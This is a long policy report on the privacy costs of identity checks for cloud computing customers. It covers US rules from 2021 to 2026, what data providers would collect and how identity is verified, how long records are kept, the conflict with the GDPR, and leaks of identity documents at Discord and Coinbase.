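# Privacy and civil-liberties costs of identity checks for cloud compute

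## What cloud identity checks are and which rules exist

A cloud identity check is how a company that rents out computers establishes who its customers are. It is usually called a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a term from banking, where the law has long required such checks. The US government has been trying to extend them to cloud companies since 2021, but has so far succeeded only in part, through its export controls on advanced chips. India went further in 2022 with a general rule that cloud companies must record who their customers are.

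Supporters want investigators to be able to trace hackers who rent servers, and they want to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting chips that US law bars them from buying. Critics worry that people who rent a server to run a website or a small business would also have to prove their legal names, that companies would have to store the proof, and that officials, thieves or a foreign government might later get hold of it.

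### Renting computers

Anyone who needs computing power can buy machines or rent them over the internet. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest providers, and many smaller hosting companies also rent out machines. A customer opens an account, chooses how many machines to rent, pays by the hour or month, and installs any software they want. This is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Web email is software as a service, because the provider chooses the program and the customer only uses it.

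How many people a rule affects depends on how it defines infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers (the "2024 proposed rule") and defined IaaS broadly. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, gives the full definition, which covers any product that supplies processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. This includes free trials, virtual private servers (slices of one physical machine that can cost a few dollars a month) and whole machines leased to a single customer. The definition therefore covers both a student's hobby server and a laboratory's cluster of ten thousand chips. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group of internet infrastructure companies,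 told the department that the definition had no coherent scope.

Opening a cloud account today normally takes little more than an email address and a payment method. The Commerce Department asked companies in 2021 what customer data they collect. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the notice of a proposed rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, reports that providers normally require these two items but that the industry has no uniform set of data. A payment card leads indirectly to a name, since the bank that issued it has usually checked the holder's identity, but the cloud company itself has seen no passport or certificate of incorporation. A firm that wants thousands of AI chips for months, however, will usually negotiate a contract, so the provider's sales staff will know who the customer is, at least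 nominally.

AI training is the reason anyone needs thousands of chips. An AI model is, in essence, a very long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, computers feed the model pieces of text, measure how badly it predicted what came next, and nudge the parameters to make the error smaller, over and over, through trillions of pieces of text (tokens). Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and they estimate it with a rule of thumb:

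training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text. One advanced chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 475 years. Ten thousand of them, wired together and each working at the same rate, would need about 17 days. Few organizations own that many chips, so many rent them, and the cloud provider can then notice that a large job is running.

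The 2024 proposed rule uses "training run" to mean any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, however small, so a student's homework exercise counts. Whether a run must be reported depends on a separate test of how large or dangerous the resulting model might be.

### Identifying customers and reporting on them

People in this debate often say "KYC" for two duties that have different costs.

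A duty to identify requires the provider to collect details about a customer, check them against documents or databases, and keep a record. The 2024 proposed rule would have made each provider write these steps down in a customer identification program (CIP). The company keeps the record until an investigator requests it through legal process, and BIS said one purpose of the rule was to make such requests easier. A duty to report requires the provider to tell the government, without being asked, what a customer is doing when the activity meets criteria that officials set in advance. Under the proposal, a provider would have had to report when it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could allow that customer to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

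An identification requirement affects many people, because even a rule about foreigners makes the provider ask all its customers whether they are foreign or American. Any harm would mostly come later, through a leak or a legal demand. A reporting requirement would affect far fewer customers, but it would tell the government about work that may be entirely lawful, without a judge or investigator first having to suspect those customers of anything. A legislature could in principle adopt either duty alone. In practice, reporting tends to require identification too, because a report that an unknown account holder is training a large model is not much use to the official who receives it.

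### What the US government wants from the checks

Concern about hackers originally motivated identity checks for cloud customers. In a 2024 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes foreign attackers who rent American servers, use them to steal data, spy or attack critical infrastructure, and then move quickly to replacement servers. Resellers, which rent capacity from a large provider and rent it out to others, make these attackers harder to trace. If a foreign reseller keeps no record of its customers, an investigator who serves a legal demand for the attacker's details may be able to identify only the reseller. BIS adds that this makes it harder to find the victims and help them defend their networks.

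The second aim came out of the US conflict with China over chips. BIS has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it long held that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this view to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014.

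A Chinese company could not freely receive advanced chips, and since November 2023 this has applied even to its own sites abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stressed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Yet the same company could rent the same chips from somebody else's data center in a third country. BIS aimed its November 2026 rule at that arrangement. BIS says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule is meant to keep buyers from getting around the chip restrictions by remote computing.

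These aims call for quite different checks. A hacker may need one cheap server for a few days, perhaps under a stolen identity, so a rule meant to catch hackers has to cover small accounts, and therefore nearly everybody. A company that trains a large model needs a great many chips for weeks, so a rule meant for such companies can exempt small customers. The hard part is finding out who owns the firm that signed the contract. Most of the loss of privacy for ordinary people therefore comes from checks aimed at hackers, although public debate since 2023 has mostly been about AI.

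### The US measures and their status in December 2026

The US has no general rule in force requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. A broader rule was proposed but never finalized, and the rules that have taken effect work through export licenses for chips.

| Measure | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 | 19 January 2021 | Still standing, but binds the Commerce Department rather than cloud companies |
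| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | Dead; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| 2024 proposed rule | 29 January 2024 | Dormant; never became law |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Dead; BIS stopped enforcement in May 2025 and rescinded most of it in November 2026 |
| Chip export rule with KYC condition | 15 January 2026 | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026 | Pending |
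| Cloud Security Act (H.R. 9546) | June 2026 | Pending |
| 2026 remote-access rule | 19 November 2026 | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

On the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers and keep records on them. The order also authorized two "special measures". Commerce could bar or restrict accounts from a foreign country where many people supply or use American servers for attacks, or accounts held by a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. It could exempt providers that follow good security practice. The order put no duty on cloud companies directly, because Commerce first had to make the rules. Commerce asked for public comments in September 2021, received 21, and took more than two years to produce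 a proposal.

By then President Biden had extended the rules to AI. Executive Order 14110, his order on AI safety, told Commerce to make US providers report whenever a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that might help in cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would also have to verify their customers or lose access to the American product. Until Commerce defined its own technical test, the order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster, about seventeen times the training run in the example above. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place.

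The 2024 proposed rule was meant to implement both orders, taking identification from the first and AI reports from the second. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, but Commerce has not issued a final rule, so the proposal is not binding. Some companies that sell compliance services write about it as though it were law.

It is less clear whether the department has formally dropped the proposal. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three main actions for BIS, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones, but no cloud identity rule. The proposal is also missing from the pending, completed and withdrawn rules in *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's 2026 agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That summary covers only rules that affect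 international trade, so the absence is weak evidence. But it is consistent with Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), which reports that BIS appeared to do rather little on export controls between January 2025 and mid-2026, compared with the previous four years.

The proposed rule is probably best described as dormant. The order underlying its AI-reporting requirements was revoked, but Executive Order 13984 still supports its identification requirements, and a later Commerce Secretary could take them up again.

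While the general rule stalled, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a KYC requirement through its export rules for chips. On 15 January 2026, it relaxed its policy on selling chips of the Nvidia H200 class to China and Macau. BIS had presumed that it would refuse these export licenses, but it now decides case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026), one condition is that the buyer must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep forbidden parties, such as military users, from accessing the chips remotely. The exporter must obtain a description of those procedures and give it to BIS.

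The exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. So a Chinese data center that wants these chips may have to check its own cloud customers, and BIS will receive some of their names before the first chip ships. BIS made the rule final on the day of publication without a prior public comment period, which the export control statute doesn't require, so people with privacy objections had no formal way to raise them in advance.

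In the same month, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which addresses the rental gap. The bill would add remote access to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip controls, so that BIS could require a license to rent out a controlled chip, much as it does to ship one. The Cloud Security Act, a House bill from June 2026, would have cloud providers report to the Commerce Department about restricted foreign customers. Neither bill has become law, and both lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

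BIS then acted without waiting for either. The 2026 remote-access rule is an interim final rule, so it binds at once and the agency takes comments afterwards. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Data centers that were already providing such computing power have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until mid-February, to obtain a license or face future export restrictions. BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception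 for qualifying American-owned buyers, because it saw a risk that chips would be diverted from those countries.

The rule applies to the chips rather than to the rental as such. Wiley Rein's lawyers read it as narrowing, but not entirely overturning, BIS's old position on cloud services, so the Remote Access Security Act still has a purpose. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say that BIS's claims in the rule about the legality of earlier data center deals with Chinese customers are contestable. Although the rule is about licenses, a data center operator can hardly tell whether it needs one until it knows who its large customers are and who owns them. Morrison Foerster therefore advises operators to review their customer due diligence.

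Several groups have objected to cloud identity rules, particularly the 2024 proposal. They include the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group; the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human-rights groups, investors and academics; the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group; and industry bodies such as the i2Coalition.

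## What customers must hand over and how identity is verified

The 2024 proposed rule lists the specific data cloud customers would have to provide for an identity check, which is far more than the usual email address and payment method.

### From sign-up to approval

Each provider would write its own customer identification program, and BIS would set only the minimum contents. A large cloud company and a ten-person hosting firm could run quite different checks, as long as each could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who its foreign customers were.

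The provider would first have to find out whether the applicant is a U.S. person and, if the applicant is a company, whether all of its beneficial owners are too. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or has "substantial control" over it, a term BIS asked the public to help define. If they are all U.S. persons, the rest of the rule would not apply, but a single foreign beneficial owner would bring the account under it. For example, a Delaware software company would be covered if a German co-founder in Berlin owned 30 percent of it.

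A foreign applicant would then supply a list of personal details, which the provider would have to verify before opening the account. The provider could inspect documents, use "non-documentary" methods such as looking the person up in a database, or both. If a company's documents left doubts, the provider would have to ask for more information about the individuals behind it, including those who sign on its behalf.

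Some honest applicants will fail the check, perhaps because a passport and a bank card spell a name differently. Providers would have to specify when they refuse an account, whether applicants can use one on restricted terms while verification is pending, and what redress is available. The proposal sets no deadline or standard for that redress. Providers would also have to tell the Commerce Department how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified, and how they would stop people who had failed the check from opening new accounts. To recognize these people when they return, a provider would probably have to keep some of their data even after turning them away.

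After approval, customers would have to report new beneficial owners, and the provider would periodically check that its information was still accurate.

BIS decided not to require national identification numbers, which it thought unnecessary and burdensome to verify. But a provider that relies on a document must keep a copy or a description of it, and a copy of a national identity card usually includes the number.

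It is less clear whether Americans would have to supply the full list of details. The explanatory notice says the minimum data requirements cover all prospective customers and only verification is limited to foreigners. The rule's text requires the list only from foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, and lets providers decide what they need from everyone else.

### What the data reveals

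| Field | What the provider would collect | What it reveals on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Full legal name, or every name a company trades under | Little if the name is common, a lot if it is rare |
| Address | Street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service | Where the customer lives or works |
| Payment | Card, account or transaction number, or a cryptocurrency wallet address | A card number leads to a bank. A Bitcoin wallet address leads to a public list of its past payments |
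| Email | Address | Often the login name for accounts elsewhere |
| Telephone | Contact details | The phone company that may know the subscriber |
| Internet protocol (IP) addresses | Each address used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time | Rough location and internet provider |
| Beneficial owners | Names and the same identifying details | Investors or partners who may never have used the account |

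Most of these fields, taken alone, only point an investigator to another source. An IP address, for example, identifies an internet connection, and an investigator usually needs the internet company's records to link it to a name. Under the proposed rule, the cloud provider would already hold both the address and the legal name. It also knows which servers the account runs, so it could connect a named person to a website or research project that is publicly anonymous. Investigators want that connection when a server has been part of an attack, but the same records would also identify the author of an anonymous blog.

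Unlike the other fields, the login history keeps growing, because the provider would record the time of every login and administrative action. BIS ties this to confirming that the same person still controls the account, and a login from an unexpected country might mean that somebody has stolen or bought it. But a few months of entries would also show when the customer works and goes on holiday, and roughly where they travel.

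### Telling foreign customers from American ones

A provider that asks every customer whether they are American also needs a way to check the answers. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) argued in its comments to BIS that this would effectively mean demanding documents. It found that, of the documents US employers accept as proof of the right to work, only a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate show that someone is a citizen or permanent resident. A driver's license does not, since foreign visitors can get one.

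This argument relies on a narrower definition of "U.S. person" than the one BIS proposed, which also includes anyone in the United States. A Brazilian student in Ohio would count as a U.S. person, and an Ohio driver's license would be fairly good evidence of it. The point about licenses is therefore weak for people who live in the country, but much stronger for Americans abroad, who qualify only through citizenship or permanent residence, which a license does not prove.

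Location is also hard to verify. On a literal reading, the Brazilian student would become a foreign customer by flying home for the summer. A hacker abroad can easily connect through an American IP address, so the provider cannot rely on IP addresses alone.

BIS proposed letting providers choose how to tell foreign customers from U.S. persons, as long as they used "reasonable due diligence" when someone claimed to be a U.S. person. It asked commenters whether the listed fields would be enough to make that distinction, so it apparently had not settled the matter. A provider might reasonably accept an American billing address, bank card and phone number for a server that costs five dollars a month. But violations could bring civil or criminal penalties, which gives a cautious provider a reason to ask for passports.

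The Center for Democracy & Technology expected many providers to keep copies of Americans' documents to prove to auditors that they had checked. It wanted BIS to specify what evidence was acceptable and to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after checking them. BIS had asked for comments on secure deletion for these accounts but did not propose to require it. The proposed rule would require safeguards, such as encryption, for records that providers keep under it, but it would not apply to an account once the provider had established that everyone behind it was a U.S. person. The safeguards therefore arguably would not cover the passport copy that an American had submitted to prove their status.

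In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone, a shutdown Fortune (2026) also reported. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

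Anthropic evidently could not sort its customers using the data it already held. But the order was harsher than the 2024 proposal. It applied by nationality, so living in Ohio would not have exempted the Brazilian student. It also took effect immediately, whereas BIS expected to give cloud providers about a year to comply, which would have given Anthropic time to collect many customers' passports.

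### Which services and companies the rule would cover

BIS said its definition of IaaS would cover content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, as well as virtual servers and whole machines. A content delivery network keeps copies of a website on servers near its visitors so pages load faster. A proxy passes on a user's traffic, so the destination site receives the proxy's address instead of the user's. Domain name resolution turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address that computers use.

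These services are an odd fit for the list, because the definition says that customers must be able to run software of their own choice, and someone using a simple proxy does not do that. BIS wanted a broad definition because foreign attackers can use many sorts of service. It excluded companies that only register domain names, since they supply no computing resources. The duties also apply to "accounts", which the proposal defines as formal business relationships with recorded transactions, so a free domain name resolver that people use without signing up would probably be exempt.

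BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every US telecommunications reseller, although BIS thought that most of them do not resell cloud services. Its cost estimates assume that each company would have 100 to 1,000 new covered accounts a year. Combined with its estimates of how many firms would take part, this gives between 2,000 and 1.8 million checks a year, a range too wide to give much idea of how many people would be affected.

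BIS estimated that each check would cost $39, or about twenty minutes of a manager's time. That is trivial when a customer rents a thousand chips, but it is nearly eight months' rent on a server that costs five dollars a month. A small host would have a strong incentive to automate the check or stop taking foreign customers.

Resellers would have to check customers as well. A US reseller would count as a provider, though it could adopt its supplier's program. A US provider could deal with a foreign reseller only if the reseller's identification program met the same minimum standards. The provider would have to give the Commerce Department a list of its foreign resellers, certify their programs every year, and hand over a copy of any program within ten days of a request. If the provider knew a reseller was not fixing its failings, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

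Requiring foreign resellers to check customers' identities would help with hackers who hide behind resellers, but it would also spread identity documents much more widely. If someone in Jakarta rents an American server through a local reseller, that reseller would check and store the customer's details, and the US government would have little direct power over how well it protected them. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there are, because the US providers treat this as confidential business information.

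Under the proposal, a provider could seek an exemption from the identification requirements by setting up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, with procedures for spotting and responding to "red flags" such as suspicious identity details or unusual account activity. The Commerce Secretary would decide whether the program was adequate after consulting defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence officials, and could revoke the exemption at any time. An exempt provider would still have to report on foreign customers' AI training.

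For customers, the exemption would replace some of the paperwork with monitoring. BIS encouraged privacy-preserving methods for detecting abuse, and would count it in a provider's favor to join an industry group that develops them. But it would also count voluntary cooperation with law enforcement, within the limits of other laws. The proposal does not limit how closely a provider may watch an account. Someone with a hobby website might well prefer monitoring to sending in a passport, but a company with confidential work on its servers might not.

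### How companies verify identity in practice

Companies often hire specialists to check identities online. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, whose other clients include Lyft, Square, Reddit and LinkedIn, according to Gizmodo. Both AI companies began checking some users' identities in 2025 and 2026, though no general identity rule required it. Their procedures give a good idea of what a cloud customer might go through.

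The customer normally starts by photographing a passport or driver's license. Verification software reads the printed details and looks for signs of forgery. The customer then takes a live selfie, which Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* describes as a way to confirm that the document belongs to the person presenting it. To compare the selfie with the document photo, the software can turn each face into a template, a set of numbers describing its geometry.

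A stolen photograph held up to the camera could defeat a simple face match, so many systems add a "liveness" check. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) that some ChatGPT users had to turn their heads and blink. OpenAI was using this check for adults whom its software had mistaken for minors. According to Huxiu, OpenAI itself learned only that the person was an adult. A cloud company would have to record much more under the 2024 proposal.

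The vendor can also look people up in outside databases. Dataconomy reports that researchers who examined leaked Persona code said it could run 269 checks, including searches of US driver's license and death records and risk scoring of cryptocurrency wallets. The code does not necessarily show which checks a given client uses, but a customer who thinks they are only showing a passport may be triggering quite a few other searches.

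OpenAI started asking developers for identification in April 2025. Its "Verified Organization" process required a government-issued ID to unlock advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The company has since added checks on businesses. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to provide its legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents and a description of its intended use. OpenAI may compare these with official registers and carry out risk screening.

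An individual who verifies their identity with OpenAI must show a physical ID with their full name, date of birth and photograph, and may have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization, so OpenAI or its vendor presumably keeps some record of them to enforce that limit. Staff cannot override a rejection, and the company gives no further details about individual decisions, but rejected users keep the access they already had. The 2024 proposal would at least have required cloud providers to plan for redress.

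Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Organizations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. ThePrint reports that the "Verification Data" described in Anthropic's privacy policy can include an image of the ID, the ID number, date of birth, a photo or video of the person, and a facial template. This part of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, applies only to consumer accounts.

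An Anthropic spokesperson said the identity checks were for a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). According to the help page, users may also see a request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine "platform integrity checks". Even so, this is a much narrower group than all foreign customers of American cloud companies.

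Anthropic says that Persona holds the IDs and selfies and that it does not copy or store the images, although its staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. It promises not to train AI models on the data or share it for marketing. Anthropic also says it decides how long Persona keeps the images, but The State of AI reports that Anthropic's policy gives no retention period. OpenAI's help page doesn't give one either.

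Persona describes itself as mainly a "data processor", a company that handles data on a client's behalf. The client therefore remains responsible for what happens to the data, even if it never stores a passport image on its own servers. The client can also still get documents that Persona stores. *We need to talk about org verification*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, points out that Persona's software lets clients retrieve customers' government IDs.

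These checks can also tell a company things it did not set out to learn, such as the nationality shown on a passport. *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their Claude accounts after verification. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, and the reports alone cannot prove it.

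In November 2026, OpenAI was also due to start voluntarily screening outside services that give their own users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). This screening resembles the proposed duty on resellers.

### Example: eight GPUs for a week

Suppose that a freelance researcher in Lisbon, a Portuguese citizen, wants to train a small AI model on eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips generally used for AI. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a week's work comes to

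8 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

This is about one fifty-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, far too little to trigger a report to the government. The identification requirements would still apply in full because they have no minimum size.

Suppose too that the researcher logs in six times a day and the provider checks passports. The records might compare as follows.

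| Data | Ordinary sign-up | Under the 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Whatever the researcher enters with the card | Full legal name, verified before the account opens |
| Address | Perhaps a billing address | Street address and the places of use |
| Email and phone | Email, and a phone number if the provider wants one | Both |
| Payment | Card details, perhaps held by a payment company | Card number or equivalent, kept with the identity record |
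| Logins | Security logs, if the provider keeps them | 42 IP addresses with times, plus any administrative actions |
| Passport | None | A copy or description |
| Time kept | Mostly up to the provider | At least two years after the account closes or was last used |

The provider may well hold most of this information already, as BIS argued about the industry generally. The passport would be new, as would the duty to keep everything together in a verified file long after the week's work ended. The researcher would get some protection in return, because a thief with a stolen card would find it harder to open an account in the researcher's name.

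An American citizen in the same Lisbon apartment would be exempt after proving their citizenship, but they might well do so with a passport that the provider then kept. If the Portuguese researcher moved to Boston, they would become a U.S. person under the proposal and would only need to prove their location. If the provider had an exemption for preventing abuse, the researcher might not need to show a passport, but a new account that suddenly ran eight GPUs around the clock might attract the provider's attention.

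## How long records are kept and what happens when they leak

The freelance researcher in Lisbon needs eight GPUs for a week, but under the rule proposed in 2024 the provider would keep the researcher's file for at least two years afterwards. A thief who broke into the provider's records during that time would get the details of a former customer.

### The proposed two-year minimum

The two-year retention period would start when the customer closed the account or last used it. The records include login history, so if someone rented a server for ten years, the provider would have to keep the record of their first login for about twelve. Two years is a minimum, and the proposal sets no deadline for deleting the data. It sets no retention period for accounts that belong entirely to Americans.

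The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose a two-year retention period so that investigators could still get the records if they came to suspect an account of hosting attacks. It called this a preliminary finding and asked the public whether another arrangement would give investigators both immediate and long-term access. Its explanation includes no figures on how old accounts usually are when investigators ask about them, so it is hard to tell why it chose two years instead of one or five. Banks must keep a customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes.

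Some investigations need old records. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, writes in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, kept its access to some victims' networks for at least five years. If such a group rented a server in the first year and then closed the account, a provider that followed the two-year minimum could delete the account's records long before anyone discovered the break-in. That is an argument for keeping records longer, although ITIF raised the case because it doubted that identity checks would stop such capable attackers.

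The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) called the retention requirement disproportionate because it would apply to every foreign customer, however unlikely they were to misuse the service. It asked BIS to make providers keep less data for a shorter time. It warned that foreign customers might otherwise move to providers with weaker security, which hackers could abuse more easily.

CDT expected the threat of audits to make providers keep copies of Americans' documents that they need to see only once, and the same pressure would apply to foreigners' documents. The proposed rule would accept a description instead of a copy, such as a single line noting that an employee checked a Portuguese passport on 3 March and found it valid. That line would be of little use to a thief. But under the text in AGORA, BIS could assess a provider's compliance every year, or whenever it thought the risk justified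 doing so, and could request an audit of the provider's identification procedures. An auditor could not tell from the line whether the employee had missed an obvious forgery, but might be able to tell from a scan of the passport.

A provider that deletes its copies therefore risks a penalty, while a leak mostly harms the customer. A cautious compliance department will probably keep the scans. BIS could change that by stating in the rule that a description is enough evidence in an audit.

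In a 2026 Federal Register notice, the president preserved the legal basis for such a requirement by extending the national emergency behind Executive Order 13984 for another year.

### European limits on keeping data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also binds American companies that offer services to people in the EU. Its data minimization principle allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle requires the company to delete or anonymize the data once it no longer needs them for that purpose. The regulation sets no general time limit, so the company has to justify the period it chooses.

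After the week in Lisbon, the provider could justify keeping an invoice for tax purposes. A passport scan would be much harder to justify keeping, since the provider would have no further business use for it. The only remaining reason would be that American investigators might one day want it.

CDT argued that the proposed retention requirement conflicts with the GDPR, which often requires companies to delete data they are not using. ITIF predicted that the EU would "inevitably act against" the identity checks because it already worried about American officials' access to Europeans' data. BIS had asked about the GDPR in 2021. In its 2024 notice, the agency said it had tried to keep the rule consistent with international obligations, either because the data were not protected or because an exemption applied. It didn't specify which data or exemption.

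The first answer works for a company's registered name, since the GDPR protects only people, but not for a freelancer's name and home address, and usually not for their IP address. The second is also doubtful, because the GDPR lets companies process data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU or member-state law. A provider would probably have to argue instead that it had a "legitimate interest" in obeying American law, and show that this interest outweighed the customer's rights. A European regulator might accept that argument for a suspicious account, but it would be harder to defend for every foreign customer, especially as the EU's highest court has struck down blanket retention of phone records.

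If the proposed American rule took effect, a provider could face penalties in the United States for deleting a file and a fine in Europe of up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for keeping it. No court has tested this conflict because the rule never became final.

Privacy rules also make investigators' work harder. Many respondents to BIS in 2021 wanted a rule that would restore access to data about domain name owners, which had become harder to get since the GDPR took effect.

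### Estimating the exposure

A simple formula shows how much a retention period adds to the number of people at risk:

records of closed accounts = active accounts × yearly closure rate × years kept

expected yearly exposure = (active accounts + records of closed accounts) × yearly chance of a breach

Suppose a provider has one million active accounts, 20 percent of them close each year and are replaced by new customers, and each year there is a 2 percent chance of a breach that exposes every record. These numbers are assumed for illustration. If the provider keeps records for two years after an account closes, it holds 1,000,000 × 0.20 × 2 = 400,000 records of former customers. Together with the active accounts, that makes 1,400,000 records, so the expected exposure is 1,400,000 × 0.02 = 28,000 records a year.

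| Years kept after closure | Records of closed accounts | All records | Expected records exposed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 400,000 | 1,400,000 | 28,000 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 40,000 |

The last column is an average over many years, most of which have no leak. A breach that exposes every record happens about once in fifty years, so the chance of at least one over ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

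Two-year retention raises the exposure by 40 percent and five-year retention doubles it. Nobody knows the chance of a breach at a typical cloud company, but these ratios are the same whatever it is. They depend on how quickly customers leave. If half of the accounts closed each year, as might happen at a host that sells cheap servers for short projects, two-year retention would double the exposure.

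Even so, under the original assumptions most of the exposure comes from current customers. A shorter retention period would protect people who have left, but not the million who still have accounts. They would benefit more if the provider held less data, and particularly if it didn't hold their passport scans.

The formula also uses a fixed chance of a breach, although stored identity documents may attract thieves. The Consumer Choice Center, in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024), warned that thousands of providers would hold years of personal data and become high-value targets. ITIF thought hackers might attack cloud companies specifically to get the scans.

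### Leaks of identity documents in 2025 and 2026

Thieves have already stolen large numbers of identity documents from companies that collected them for checks. None of the three leaks below involved a company checking cloud customers under a government rule, but the companies stored the same kinds of documents and used similar contractors and vendors.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that someone had broken into its customer support system through an outside contractor. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) reports that government ID photos of about 70,000 users may have leaked. The hackers also had access to names, email addresses, IP addresses, the last four digits of some payment cards, and messages to support staff. They claimed to have more than two million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000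 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Discord told The Record that the hackers' numbers were wrong and part of an attempt to extort money from it.

Discord blamed the contractor, 5CA. According to BeyondMachines' *Discord reports breach at third-party customer service provider exposing user information* (2025), 5CA denied that anyone had broken into its own systems and suggested that human error might be responsible. The known harms are the exposure itself and the extortion attempt. Discord's notice doesn't mention any fraud against the users, though stolen IDs can remain useful to criminals for years.

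The photos were in the support system because users had appealed against decisions about their age. Appeals could create the same problem for cloud customers. A customer whose passport fails an automatic check will probably send it again to a support agent, which leaves a second copy in a different system. The redress in the 2024 proposal could therefore increase the amount of data exposed in a leak, unless providers delete these copies when they close the case.

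The leak at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, did much more obvious damage. It affected 69,461 people, according to the company's filing on Maine's *Data Breach Notifications* page. The stolen data included photos of passports and other IDs, dates of birth, bank account numbers, balances and transaction histories, according to The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*. Starting in December 2024, criminals bribed overseas support agents to copy the data. In May 2025 they demanded $20 million to keep quiet, and Coinbase refused.

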